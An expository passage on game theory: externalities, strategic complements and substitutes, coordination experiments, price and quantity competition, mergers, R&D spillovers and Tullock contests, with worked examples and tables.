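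$$\pi_1(z_1, z_2) \ge \pi_1(y_1, z_2) > \pi_1(y_1, y_2),$$

so player 1 prefers $z$, in which player 2 does more. Exchanging the players' roles shows that player 2 prefers $y$, in which player 1 does more. With negative externalities, each prefers the equilibrium in which the other does less.

The neighbours who pay to light a shared lane have payoffs $2\sqrt{s_i + s_j} - s_i$, and any split of a total contribution of 1 between them is an equilibrium. The table shows three of these equilibria and one other outcome for comparison.

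| Contributions | First neighbour's payoff | Second neighbour's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 (equilibrium) | 1 | 2 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 (equilibrium) | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| 0 and 1 (equilibrium) | 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 2 (not an equilibrium) | 2 | 2 |

The neighbours rank the equilibria differently, but both would do at least as well contributing 2 each as they do in any equilibrium. They disagree about who should pay, and in equilibrium they pay too little in total.

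When both best responses slope the same way, the players prefer the same equilibrium if the sign product from the last section is positive and different ones if it is negative, however the strategies are labeled. When player 1's best response slopes down and player 2's slopes up, a two-player game with unique best responses can't have two equilibria. If player 1 did more in one of them, player 2 would do at least as much there as in the other, but then player 1's best response would be to do no more there, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies with the players' roles swapped.

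With more players, it is still true under strategic substitutes that no two equilibria are comparable, so when there are several, none is the largest or the smallest, as Roy and Sabarwal (2010) report in *Monotone Comparative Statics for Games With Strategic Substitutes*. Monaco and Sabarwal (2012), in *Monotone Comparative Statics in Games with both Strategic Complements and Strategic Substitutes*, report that the same holds if just one player has a unique best response that falls strictly as the others do more, however the other players behave.

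Players may be stuck with an inefficient equilibrium even if they can make agreements, when nobody can enforce them. An equilibrium is *coalition-proof* if no group can gain from a joint change that its members would carry out. Members would carry out a change if no smaller group among them could gain by making a further change that its own members would carry out. The inefficient equilibrium between two Cournot firms is coalition-proof. Both firms would gain by agreeing to make 1/4 each, but each would then want to make 3/8, so the agreement would collapse.

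Yi (1999), in *On the coalition-proofness of the Pareto frontier*, studied games with strategic substitutes and monotone externalities that either have three players or give each player a payoff that depends only on their own strategy and the sum of the others'. Yi showed that an equilibrium of such a game is coalition-proof if no other equilibrium is a Pareto improvement on it. Quartieri and Shinohara (2015), in *Coalition-proofness in a class of games with strategic substitutes*, studied games in which the others' strategies affect a player only through a single index, such as total output. They proved that every equilibrium of these games is coalition-proof and that no equilibrium is better for everyone than another. Coalition-proofness therefore can't narrow down the equilibria, even if the players can talk.

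Stricter tests don't help much either. Shinohara (2020), in *Coalitional equilibria in non-cooperative games with strategic substitutes*, let a group make any joint change that leaves none of its members wanting to move alone, and every equilibrium survived that too. Requiring an equilibrium to withstand every joint change, including those the players would immediately abandon, would be too strict, because any smooth interior equilibrium with monotone externalities fails that test.

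### Do people find the best equilibrium?

Players may fail to play an equilibrium even when they all agree it is the best one. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested whether players would choose the best equilibrium in a game where a team's output depends on whoever works least. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, describes the design and results in detail.

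In the main treatment, 14 to 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without communicating. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for every unit of their own. After each round, the experimenters announced the lowest effort. A student's extra effort never harms the others, and it helps them if that student alone was holding the group back. Any common effort is an equilibrium, because a student who alone works harder pays 10 cents per extra unit and gains nothing, while one who works less saves 10 cents per unit but loses 20. The payoff rises from 70 cents each if everyone chooses 1 to \$1.30 each if everyone chooses 7. The best equilibrium is fully efficient here, and no student could earn more by deviating from it.

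Most groups played several versions in a row. In the second version effort was free, and in the third it cost 10 cents again. Some students then played the original game in small groups, nearly all of them pairs.

| Version | Cost per unit of effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Large group | 10 cents | 72% reached the lowest effort within 10 rounds |
| Large group, free effort | None | 84% began at the highest effort and 96% were there by round 5 |
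| Large group again | 10 cents | 84% reached the lowest effort within 5 rounds |
| Same partner every round | 10 cents | 90% reached the highest effort within 7 rounds |
| New partner every round | 10 cents | No clear trend |

The students evidently understood the game, since nearly all of them chose the highest effort, 7, when effort was free. A few minutes later, once effort had a cost, the same students fell to 1. Crawford attributes this to uncertainty about what others will do.

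The larger the group, the surer a student must be of each of the others before choosing 7. Suppose a student expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1, independently. Choosing 7 earns \$1.30 if everyone else does so and 10 cents otherwise, while choosing 1 always earns 70 cents. So 7 is worth the risk only if the chance that *everyone* else chooses it is above one half. This requires being more than 50% sure of the other student in a pair, but more than 95% sure of each of 15 others.

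Students who changed partners every round didn't converge on high effort, however, so small groups alone weren't enough to produce it. Students who kept the same partner could also hope to influence that partner's later choices, so they were playing a different game.

Van Huyck and colleagues also ran experiments in which payoffs depended on the group's *median* effort and on how close each player was to it. Everyone again did best if all chose 7. Crawford reports that, with three minor exceptions, groups converged completely on the median from the first round, which was neither the best equilibrium nor the worst.

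*Comparing Models of Strategic Thinking* later compared several theories of how people choose in these games. The theory that people play the equilibrium with the highest payoffs, with some errors, usually fitted better than theories in which each person reasons only a few steps about the others. So the appeal of the best equilibrium does seem to influence choices, even though it wasn't enough to keep large groups at high effort. In other experiments, groups coordinated on more efficient outcomes when they competed with each other, both when only the group with the higher minimum was paid and when both groups were paid but the winners got a bonus.

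### When people care only about each other's payoffs

Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, identify a class of games in which every equilibrium is Pareto-efficient even when externalities are large. In these games, other players' actions affect a player only through those other players' payoffs.

Suppose that two sisters each choose the fraction $x_i$ of a weekend to spend climbing. Each enjoys her own weekend by the amount $x_i(1 - x_i)$, which is highest at $x_i = 1/2$. Each is also happier when her sister is happy, so that

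$$u_i = x_i(1 - x_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}u_j.$$

Solving the two equations together gives

$$u_i = \tfrac{4}{3}x_i(1 - x_i) + \tfrac{2}{3}x_j(1 - x_j).$$

Each sister chooses 1/2, which is what the other wants her to choose. If they resented each other's happiness, with $-\frac{1}{2}u_j$ in place of $+\frac{1}{2}u_j$, they would still choose 1/2. The outcome would still be efficient, because it maximizes the sum of their payoffs.

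Now suppose that climbing is dangerous and each sister worries about the other, so she gets $x_i(1 - x_i) - \frac{1}{2}x_j$. Each still chooses 1/2, and both get 0. If both cut back to 1/4, each would get 1/16.

In both versions, a sister who climbs slightly less than 1/2 barely changes her own enjoyment. In the first version, the other sister cares only about that enjoyment, so the externality vanishes at the equilibrium. The externality is also not monotone, since more climbing by one sister pleases the other up to 1/2 and displeases her after that. In the second version, the other sister cares about the climbing itself, so the externality remains at the equilibrium. Ray and Vohra offer this contrast as an intuition for smooth games, but their proof requires neither smooth payoffs nor numerical strategies.

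In one economic example, firms in a country decide whether to industrialize. A firm's profit adds to national income, and higher income raises demand for every other firm's product. If this is the only link between firms, a firm that makes a profit by industrializing helps the others, and a firm that makes a loss hurts them. The choice that is better for each firm is therefore also better for the others.

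The theorem requires some discipline on how payoffs feed into each other. Each player's payoff must depend continuously on the others' payoffs. The feedback must also settle down to a single set of payoffs for any choice of actions, including when one holds some players' payoffs fixed. Ray and Vohra show what can go wrong with a pair of enemies who each drink an amount of whiskey $x_i$ between 0 and 1 and have payoffs

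$$u_i = x_i - 2u_j.$$

If one becomes slightly happier, the other becomes twice as unhappy, which makes the first four times as happy again, and so on without end. The equations still have a unique solution,

$$u_i = -\tfrac{1}{3}x_i + \tfrac{2}{3}x_j,$$

but it is a prisoner's dilemma. Each drinks nothing and gets 0, although both would get 1/3 if they drank all they could.

Any ordinary prisoner's dilemma can be rewritten so that each player appears to care only about the other's payoff. Ray and Vohra prove that in any such rewriting, either the feedback between payoffs fails to settle on a single set of payoffs, or one player's payoff jumps suddenly as the other's changes.

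## Quantity and price competition between firms

A rival's extra output harms a firm by pushing down the price, while a rival's higher price helps it by sending customers over.

In the earlier price game on a street, every customer bought from one shop or the other, so the shops could raise their prices together without losing any sales. Usually some customers would give up and buy nothing. Suppose instead that firm $i$ sells

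$$q_i = 1 - p_i + \tfrac{1}{2}p_j$$

when it charges $p_i$ and its rival charges $p_j$, and that production costs nothing. If a firm raises its price by 0.1, its sales fall by 0.1. Half of those sales go to the rival and half disappear.

Firm $i$ earns $p_i(1 - p_i + p_j/2)$, so a higher $p_j$ raises its profit at the rate $p_i/2$. Its best response is $1/2 + p_j/4$. In equilibrium both firms charge 2/3 and earn 4/9. If both charge the same price $p$, each earns $p(1 - p/2)$, which reaches its maximum of 1/2 at a price of 1. But if one firm charges 1, the other does best by charging 3/4, which earns it 9/16 and leaves its rival with 3/8.

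Real firms don't always respond to each other's prices as they do here. Vives and Vravosinos cite a study of Belgian manufacturers in which large firms' prices were strong strategic complements, while small firms' prices showed no such effect.

### The same market with quantities

Firms could also choose how much to sell and let prices adjust. Solving the two demand equations for the prices gives

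$$p_i = 2 - \tfrac{4}{3}q_i - \tfrac{2}{3}q_j.$$

When firms choose quantities, a rival's higher output does harm, and best responses slope down. In equilibrium each firm sells 3/5 at a price of 4/5 and earns 0.48. With the same customers and products, each earns only 0.44 when both choose prices, so competition in quantities is gentler.

Price and quantity competition differ in how many extra sales a firm expects from a price cut. If the rival's price is fixed, a cut of 0.1 brings in 0.1 units of extra sales. If the rival's quantity is fixed, the rival has to lower its own price to keep selling that quantity, so the same cut brings in only 0.075 units.

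Singh and Vives (1984), in *Price and Quantity Competition in a Differentiated Duopoly*, asked whether a firm would choose to commit to a price or a quantity in its contract with customers. When the products are substitutes, committing to a quantity is a dominant strategy. The table gives a firm's profit in the market above.

| | Rival sets a price | Rival sets a quantity |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm sets a price** | 0.444 | 0.444 |
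| **Firm sets a quantity** | 0.479 | 0.480 |

A firm that binds itself to a quantity makes its rival's price cuts less rewarding, so the rival charges more.

### Products that people use together

Now suppose that one firm sells coffee machines and the other sells the capsules. Economists call such goods *complements*, which describes how customers use them and not how the firms' incentives interact. If capsules become dearer, fewer people buy the machine. Changing one sign in the demand equation captures this:

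$$q_i = 1 - p_i - \tfrac{1}{2}p_j.$$

An increase in firm $j$'s price now reduces firm $i$'s profit at the rate $p_i/2$, and firm $i$'s best response, $1/2 - p_j/4$, slopes down. In equilibrium, both firms charge 2/5 and each earns 0.16. If both cut their price to 1/3, each would earn more, 1/6, and customers would benefit too.

The effect of one firm's quantity on the other firm also changes sign when their products are complements, such as coffee machines and capsules. When one firm sells more machines, demand for capsules rises, which helps the capsule maker and gives it a reason to sell more.

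| Firms choose | Substitute goods | Complementary goods |
|---|---|---|
| **Prices** | Positive externality, best responses slope up | Negative externality, best responses slope down |
| **Quantities** | Negative externality, best responses slope down | Positive externality, best responses slope up |

Singh and Vives analyse this duality, in which price competition between complements has the same signs as quantity competition between substitutes. Relabelling can't explain the change from one column to the other, because the sign product also changes. With complements, the price contract is dominant. In the example, competing in quantities would leave each firm with a profit of only 0.148.

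Some of these results depend on there being two similar firms. Häckner (2000), in *A Note on Price and Quantity Competition in Differentiated Oligopolies*, showed that when more than two firms sell complementary goods of very different quality, prices can be higher under price competition than under quantity competition. When the goods are substitutes, a high-quality firm may earn more under price competition. Ercoskun, Gokcekli and colleagues (2026), in *Licensing in a Differentiated Product Duopoly With Price and Quantity Contracts*, studied two firms with different costs, where the more efficient firm can license its technology to the other. In their numerical results for complements, both firms still choose to set prices rather than quantities.

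### When the products are identical

Suppose two firms sell exactly the same thing, production is free, and all customers buy from the cheaper firm. Total sales are 1 minus the lower price, and the firms split them equally if they charge the same price. A firm that charges 1/2 earns nothing if its rival charges less, 1/8 if the rival charges the same, and 1/4 if the rival charges more. An increase in the rival's price never lowers the firm's profit and can raise it, but only through a jump where the two prices are equal. At every other rival price, the derivative of the firm's profit with respect to that price is zero.

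In the only equilibrium, both firms charge zero and earn nothing. If both charged 0.01, each would earn about 0.005. The calculus in the last section would suggest that small joint changes make no difference, since neither firm's profit changes when one alone raises its price. It fails here because profits jump when one price passes the other. Von Stengel's weaker condition isn't much use either. A firm often has no best response along which to check it, because the firm wants to undercut its rival by as little as possible and there is no smallest amount.

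This outcome changes if firms must build capacity before they sell. Kreps and Scheinkman, in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, studied firms that choose how much to produce, see each other's choices, and then compete on price. Under mild assumptions about demand, the result is the Cournot outcome. So a market where firms post prices may still behave like a quantity game. Daughety (2019), in *Cournot Competition*, cautions that the result depends on which customers the lower-priced firm serves before it runs out.

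### Whose welfare counts

So far "inefficient" has meant inefficient for the firms. Their customers aren't players in the game, but the outcome affects them too. *Consumer surplus* is the most buyers would have paid for what they bought, minus what they did pay. *Total surplus* is consumer surplus plus the firms' profits. The table shows both for the Cournot game from the first section, where the price is 1 minus total output.

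| | Total output | Price | Combined profits | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Collusion** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| **Equilibrium** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 |
| **Competitive output** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The competitive output is the one at which the price equals the cost of production, here zero. In equilibrium the firms produce more than would maximize their joint profit, but less than would be best for society. If one firm produces slightly more than its equilibrium output, its own profit barely changes. Each extra unit has a negative externality of 1/3 on its rival and a larger positive externality of 2/3 on customers, because everything they buy gets cheaper.

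Price competition in the market with substitute goods gives a total surplus of about 1.78, compared with 1.68 under quantity competition and 1.5 under collusion. Daughety reports that Singh and Vives proved that price competition gives a higher surplus than quantity competition for two firms with linear, symmetric demand and constant costs. The ranking can reverse if firms first invest in research, because quantity competition leaves them with higher profits, which may encourage research that they would otherwise do too little of.

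Customers would do even better if each firm cared only about earning more than its rival. *Contest vs. Competition in Cournot Duopoly* (2025) compares this behavior with ordinary profit-seeking. In the simple Cournot game, the difference between firm $i$'s profit and firm $j$'s is $s_i(1 - s_i) - s_j(1 - s_j)$, because the terms that involve both outputs cancel. Each firm maximizes its profit relative to its rival's by producing 1/2, and the price falls to zero.

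More output isn't always better for society when firms' costs differ. In an example from Daughety, the price is 20 minus total output, firm 1's unit cost is 13 and firm 2's is 8. If firm 1's cost falls to 12, total output rises but society is worse off, as the table shows.

| Firm 1's unit cost | Consumer surplus | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **13** | 20.06 | 0.44 | 32.11 | 52.61 |
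| **12** | 22.22 | 1.78 | 28.44 | 52.44 |

Customers and firm 1 both gain, but firm 2 loses more than their combined gain, because firm 1 takes over production that firm 2 could have done more cheaply. Without firm 1, total surplus would be 54, even though firm 2 would have a monopoly. A firm deciding whether to enter a market ignores the profit it takes from others. Vives and Vravosinos describe a general tendency towards too much entry when new firms take business from old ones. This tendency may reverse if the firms already share some owners before entry, since those owners take the lost profit into account.

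### What happens when two firms merge

A merged firm takes into account the effect that each of its parts has on the other, so a merger removes the externality between them. Still, Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983) showed in *Losses From Horizontal Merger* that a merger in a Cournot market can leave the merging firms worse off.

In the simple Cournot market with three firms, each firm produces 1/4 and earns 1/16, so any two of them earn 1/8 together. If two merge, the market has two firms, each of which produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. The merger therefore reduces the pair's combined profit from 1/8 to 1/9, while the outsider's profit rises from 1/16 to 1/9.

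An earlier version, *Losses from Merger* (1980), splits the change into two steps. With the outsider's output held at 1/4, the merged firm would cut its own from 1/2 to 3/8 and earn 9/64, a little more than before. But the outsider responds by expanding, which costs the merged firm more than it had gained.

Deneckere and Davidson (1985), in *Incentives to Form Coalitions with Bertrand Competition*, found the opposite under price competition with differentiated products. Mergers of any size are profitable, and larger ones are more profitable. Suppose each of three firms sells $1 - p_i + (p_j + p_k)/4$. Each charges 2/3 and earns 4/9, as in the two-firm game. If two merge, they raise their prices to about 0.78, and the outsider raises its own to about 0.70 in response.

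| | Quantity competition | Price competition |
|---|---|---|
| **Merging pair, before** | 0.125 | 0.889 |
| **Merging pair, if the outsider doesn't respond** | 0.141 | 0.907 |
| **Merging pair, after the outsider responds** | 0.111 | 0.919 |
| **Outsider, before** | 0.063 | 0.444 |
| **Outsider, after** | 0.111 | 0.484 |

In both markets, the merging firms' change in behaviour helps the outsider. The sign product is negative for quantities, so the outsider's response hurts the merging firms, and positive for prices, so the response helps them. The outsider does better than either merging firm in both cases, so each firm might prefer to let the other two merge.

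If the merged Cournot firm kept making 1/2, as its two parts did before, and the outsider stayed at 1/4, nobody would lose anything. But this isn't an equilibrium, because the merged firm would then want to cut its output to 3/8. If the merged firm could commit to its output first, a merger would never cause a loss, as Salant and colleagues note.

With identical firms, constant unit costs and linear demand, a merger that leaves some firms outside always lowers the merging firms' combined profit if it involves less than 80% of the industry. In an industry of five firms, a merger of four exactly breaks even. In a large enough industry, even a merger of 98% of the firms can be unprofitable. Salant and colleagues list three possibilities without choosing between them: many real mergers are mistakes, executives avoid the bad ones, or firms don't behave as the Cournot model assumes. Cost savings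 can also make a merger profitable. Daughety points to work in which mergers are profitable because each firm's unit costs rise steeply with output.

Cost savings also affect the analysis of mergers under price competition. *Cores of 3-distant convex games* (2026) studies price-setting firms that, when they merge, all produce at the lowest cost among them. Without these savings, a firm adds at least as much value to a large group as to a smaller group within it, a property called *convexity*. The paper shows that convexity can fail when mergers cut costs, and gives a limit on the savings within which a weaker version still holds. Because it values each group by the profit the group can guarantee itself, it leaves out outsiders' self-interested response, on which Deneckere and Davidson's explanation depends.

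### Research that leaks to a rival

A firm that finds a cheaper way to produce becomes a stronger competitor, which harms its rival, but the rival may also benefit by learning from the discovery. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) presents a model in which either effect can be larger.

Two firms first choose amounts of research, $x_i$ and $x_j$, and then compete in quantities. Firm $i$'s unit cost is

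$$c_i = A - x_i - \beta x_j,$$

where $\beta$, the leakage rate, is the fraction of a rival's cost reduction that a firm gets for free. If the price is $a - b(q_i + q_j)$, combining the two firms' best responses in the second stage gives

$$q_i = \frac{a - 2c_i + c_j}{3b}.$$

A fall in a firm's own cost raises its output by twice as much as an equal fall in its rival's cost lowers it. One more unit of research by firm $j$ reduces firm $i$'s cost by $\beta$ and firm $j$'s own cost by 1, so firm $i$'s output changes by

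$$\frac{2\beta - 1}{3b}.$$

Firm $i$'s profit before paying for research is $b q_i^2$, which rises with its output. The rival's research therefore harms firm $i$ if the leakage rate is below 1/2 and helps it if the rate is above 1/2.

The slope of the best response also changes sign at 1/2. Cutting costs is worth more to a firm that sells more, so whatever raises $q_i$ also gives firm $i$ a stronger reason to do research. Research therefore has the same signs as a Cournot game below 1/2 and as price competition between substitutes above it.

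Suppose the firms agree on how much research to do but still compete in the product market. The table uses a price of $2 - q_i - q_j$, a starting unit cost of 1, and a research cost of $x_i^2$.

| Leakage rate | Research per firm, chosen separately | Research per firm, chosen jointly | Total output, separately | Total output, jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| **1/2** | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
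| **1** | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 1.20 |

When research harms the rival, firms that cooperate on research agree to do less of it, and customers have less to buy at a higher price. When research helps the rival, the firms agree to do more, and customers gain as well. With full leakage, customers would be worse off if the firms also merged their sales. Each firm would do 0.5 units of research, but total output would be 1, compared with 1.2 when they cooperate only on research.

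D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's original article had an inequality the wrong way round, which affected its conclusions for low leakage. In their 1990 erratum, firms that compete throughout do at least as much research as fully merged ones when the leakage rate is 0.4 or less. The erratum also treats this rate as dependent on circumstances. General research leaks more than work on a specific product, and sharing a laboratory may raise the rate to 1.

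With more than two firms, the same research can help one competitor and harm another. In *The R&D Productivity Puzzle* (2025), a Cournot firm's research lowers only its own costs and those of the firms it collaborates with. If two of three firms are partners, the model's cost and output equations imply that research by one partner raises the other's output and lowers the third firm's by the same amount, so no relabelling can make both effects positive. The model also implies that a firm gains less from its own research when it has more partners, because more of its competitors benefit.

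### When a new competitor makes the others richer

In a typical Cournot market, a new firm adds output, the price falls, and the existing firms' profits fall. Sekeris and Siqueira (2020), in *Payoff-Improving Competition*, show that entry can instead raise everyone's payoff, despite the negative externality. This requires outputs to be strategic complements for the existing firms, which happens if the price curve bends sharply enough.

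One of the price curves in their example is $Q^{-3} + Q^{-3/2}$, where $Q$ is total output. Two firms with no costs each make about 0.79 in equilibrium. The price is 0.75 and each earns 0.60. Now let a third firm appear, with a unit cost of 0.9. It can't make money at a price of 0.75, so the old equilibrium is still there. But there is also a new one:

| | Old equilibrium | New equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
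| **Output of each existing firm** | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| **Output of the new firm** | 0 | 0.04 |
| **Price** | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| **Profit of each existing firm** | 0.60 | 0.65 |

If both existing firms produce slightly less than in the old equilibrium, each wants to cut output further. Without the third firm, they would keep cutting. The third firm starts producing once the price passes 0.9 and produces more as the other two cut back, so the market settles at a lower total output. All three firms are better off than before, but their customers pay more.

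The old equilibrium in this example is a weak benchmark, though, because two firms would have trouble staying in it, while three firms could stay in the new one. Under a standard condition given by Daughety, two firms return to equilibrium after a small disturbance if the slopes of their best responses multiply to less than 1. Here each slope is 5/3, so the product is about 2.8, and a small change in either firm's output would drive both further from equilibrium.

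A new seller's entry can leave both the existing sellers and the buyers better off. *The effects of entry in bilateral oligopoly* (Dickson, 2013) gives an example in a market where buyers as well as sellers can influence the price.

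## Contests for a prize

Firms also compete for things that only one of them can win, such as a patent or a government contract. So do lobbyists, litigants and armies, and the losers don't get their money back. The standard model is the *Tullock contest*, which Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980 and which works like a raffle. Two players want a prize worth $V$. Player $i$ spends $x_i$ on tickets and a draw picks the winner, so player $i$ wins with probability $x_i/(x_i + x_j)$ but pays $x_i$ either way:

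$$\pi_i = V\frac{x_i}{x_i + x_j} - x_i.$$

If nobody buys a ticket, a coin toss decides.

When the rival buys more tickets, player $i$'s payoff changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \pi_i}{\partial x_j} = -\frac{V x_i}{(x_i + x_j)^2},$$

which is negative whenever player $i$ has any tickets at all. The effect on player $i$'s incentives has no such fixed direction. The marginal gain from spending more is $V x_j/(x_i + x_j)^2 - 1$, and the cross-derivative is

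$$\frac{\partial^2 \pi_i}{\partial x_i \, \partial x_j} = \frac{V(x_i - x_j)}{(x_i + x_j)^3}.$$

When a rival spends more, player $i$ has a stronger incentive to spend if player $i$ is ahead, and a weaker one if player $i$ is behind. So a Tullock contest, though it has monotone externalities, is a game of neither strategic complements nor strategic substitutes.

A player's best response to a rival who spends $x_j$ on a prize worth $V$ is to spend $\sqrt{V x_j} - x_j$, which rises until $x_j$ reaches $V/4$ and then falls. With a prize of 100, the best response is 16 against a rival who spends 4, 25 against one who spends 25, and 16 again against one who spends 64. It rises and then falls because a little spending is nearly enough to beat a weak rival, while extra spending barely changes the odds against a very heavy spender.

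### Why the spending is wasted

In equilibrium, each player spends $V/4$. With a prize of 100, each spends 25, wins half the time and earns 25 on average. If both spent 10 instead, each would still win half the time but would earn 40.

If both players cut their spending by the same proportion, their odds stay the same and both save money. Their payoffs always add up to the prize minus total spending, so their combined payoff is highest when neither spends anything and a coin toss decides the winner. That outcome isn't stable, because either player could then win for certain by buying a single ticket.

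At the equilibrium, one more unit of spending raises a player's chance of winning by about one percentage point. That increase is worth 1, exactly what it costs. The rival's chance falls by the same amount, so the rival loses 1, but the spender doesn't take that loss into account.

With $n$ players, each spends $(n-1)V/n^2$, and *Behavior in Contests* (Sheremeta, 2014) notes that this is the only equilibrium. The table gives the results for a prize of 100.

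| Players | Spending per player | Total spending | Expected payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Total spending is $(n-1)V/n$, which approaches the whole prize as the number of players grows. A ticket is worth the prize divided by the number of tickets sold. Someone who already holds half the tickets is reluctant to buy more, because each new one makes the old ones less valuable. With many players, each holds too few tickets for this loss to matter much, so they keep buying until a ticket is worth barely more than it costs.

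### When effort is worth something to others

The sponsor of a prize may benefit from the contestants' effort. Suppose a company offers a bonus of \$100 to one of two salespeople, with each one's chance equal to their share of the total effort. A unit of effort costs a salesperson \$1 and brings the company \$3 in profit. In equilibrium, the salespeople supply 50 units between them and each gain \$25 on average after the cost of their effort, while the company makes \$50 after paying the bonus. Both salespeople would be better off if they agreed to make almost no effort, but the company would then pay \$100 and get almost nothing in return.

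Each unit of effort adds \$2 to the combined payoff of all three, so the equilibrium has too little effort. The company gains from the effort, just as the Cournot firms' customers gained from output that the firms would together have preferred to reduce. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, makes the same exception for research races, where society may want the extra research even though the racers would rather do less. Whether a contest is wasteful therefore depends on what people do to win. Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2010), in *A generalized Tullock contest*, suggest that an organizer might want to maximize effort in sport and minimize it in lobbying or elections.

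### Favourites and underdogs

Now let the prize be worth 2 to player 1 and 1 to player 2. Setting each player's marginal gain to zero gives

$$2x_2 = (x_1 + x_2)^2 \quad \text{and} \quad x_1 = (x_1 + x_2)^2.$$

So $x_1 = 2x_2$, and substituting this back gives $x_1 = 4/9$ and $x_2 = 2/9$. Player 1 wins two times out of three and is the *favourite*, while player 2 is the *underdog*. Their payoffs are 8/9 and 1/9.

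Differences in cost work in the same way. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* writes the general payoff with a separate prize value $v_i$ and unit cost $c_i$ for each player. Dividing that payoff by $c_i$ shows that only the ratio $v_i/c_i$ affects behaviour, so a lobbyist who works at half the cost behaves like one who wants the prize twice as much. (*Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) allows any number of players.)

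The players' combined payoff is highest, at 2, when player 1 gets the prize and neither player spends anything. In equilibrium their payoffs add up to only 1. Two thirds of the loss is spending, and the rest arises because the player who values the prize less wins it a third of the time.

At this equilibrium the favourite's best response has a slope of $1/2$ and the underdog's a slope of $-1/4$. If the underdog tries harder, the race gets closer and the favourite's next unit of effort matters more. The underdog reduces its effort when the favourite tries harder, because the race becomes less close. Both externalities are negative, so the sign product is positive when the favourite responds and negative when the underdog does. This is why the two would want to commit in opposite directions, as Avinash Dixit showed in 1987.

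Heller and Winter list unequal contests among their games of opposing differences, which is accurate near the equilibrium but not everywhere. The underdog's best response rises until the favourite spends 1/4, then falls. The favourite's best response also falls once the underdog spends more than 1/2, although the underdog would never find it worthwhile to spend that much, whatever the favourite spends. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi avoid this problem by classifying players only by the slopes of their best responses at the equilibrium.

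With three or more equal players, each spends less than the others combined, so each is in the underdog's position and spends less when the others spend more.

### When a rival's effort helps

A laboratory that loses a research race may still learn from the winner, and the winner may have learned from the loser. In Chowdhury and Sheremeta's version of this, each player receives $\beta_1$ times the rival's effort after winning and $\beta_2$ times the rival's effort after losing. With a prize of $W$, each player's equilibrium effort is

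$$\frac{W}{4 - \beta_1 + \beta_2}.$$

Players try harder if they learn something by winning, and less hard if they learn something by losing. Chowdhury and Sheremeta compare the second case to a country that doesn't protect inventions, where firms wait for others to do the research.

At the equilibrium, an extra unit of effort by the rival changes a player's payoff by $(\beta_1 + \beta_2)/2 - 1$. It therefore helps if the two rates add up to more than 2. For a prize of 100:

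| Benefit to the winner ($\beta_1$) | Benefit to the loser ($\beta_2$) | Effort per player | Payoff per player | Effect of one more unit by the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 40 | −1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 25 | 75 | +1 |

When the two rates are equal, the benefit is a multiple of $x_j$ added to player $i$'s payoff, like the term that turned the Cournot game into the flatmates' game, so effort stays at 25. In the last row, both players would gain if both increased their effort, but the externality isn't monotone. If both players' effort were only 5, another unit of effort by the rival would still lower a player's payoff by 3, because effort shifts the odds so much at low levels.

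One might expect the sign to change as well if effort makes the prize bigger. Suppose the prize is $W$ plus a fraction $a$ of everyone's spending. The payoff is then

$$\frac{x_i}{x_i + x_j}\bigl(W + a(x_i + x_j)\bigr) - x_i = W\frac{x_i}{x_i + x_j} - (1 - a)x_i.$$

The rival's contribution to the prize drops out of player $i$'s payoff because it enlarges the part of the prize that comes from spending but makes player $i$ less likely to win that part, and the two effects cancel exactly. The game is then an ordinary contest with a lower cost per unit of spending. Each player spends $W/(4(1-a))$, and a rival's spending still does harm. For a rival's spending to help, the prize would have to grow more than in proportion to total spending, so that each unit a player spent was worth more as others spent more.

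In another type of contest, the *all-pay auction*, whoever spends the most always wins, and everyone pays what they spent. If the players know each other's spending, at least one always wants to change their own, so in equilibrium they choose at random. With a prize of 100, each is equally likely to spend any amount from 0 to 100, and their combined spending averages 100. A rival's extra spending harms a player only if it overtakes the player's own spending, in which case the player loses the whole prize.

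*Contests with Rank-Order Spillovers* (Baye, Kovenock and De Vries, 2012) solves a large family of such contests in which the rival's spending can also directly affect the winner's and loser's payoffs. In one example, a firm's research benefits its rival. If the benefit is the same whether the rival wins or loses, the firms spend exactly as they would without it, as in the Tullock contest. More research by the rival then raises a firm's payoff, except at the point where the rival overtakes it.

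In another of Baye and colleagues' examples, nothing is wasted because the winner's payment goes to the loser. Two partners are splitting up, and each values sole ownership of their business at 100. Each names a price, and whoever names the higher one pays it to the other and keeps the business. In equilibrium both name 50, and each ends up with a payoff of 50.

Players may also care who beats them. In *Contests with network-based externalities*, Boosey and Brown study contests in which a win also benefits, or harms, the losers connected to the winner. Suppose three players spend equally, and one of them has a friend among the other two. If the friend spends more, the friend's chance of winning rises, and half of that increase comes from the player's chance and half from the stranger's. The friend's extra spending therefore helps the player if the player values the friend's victory more than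 half as much as their own.

### What people do in the laboratory

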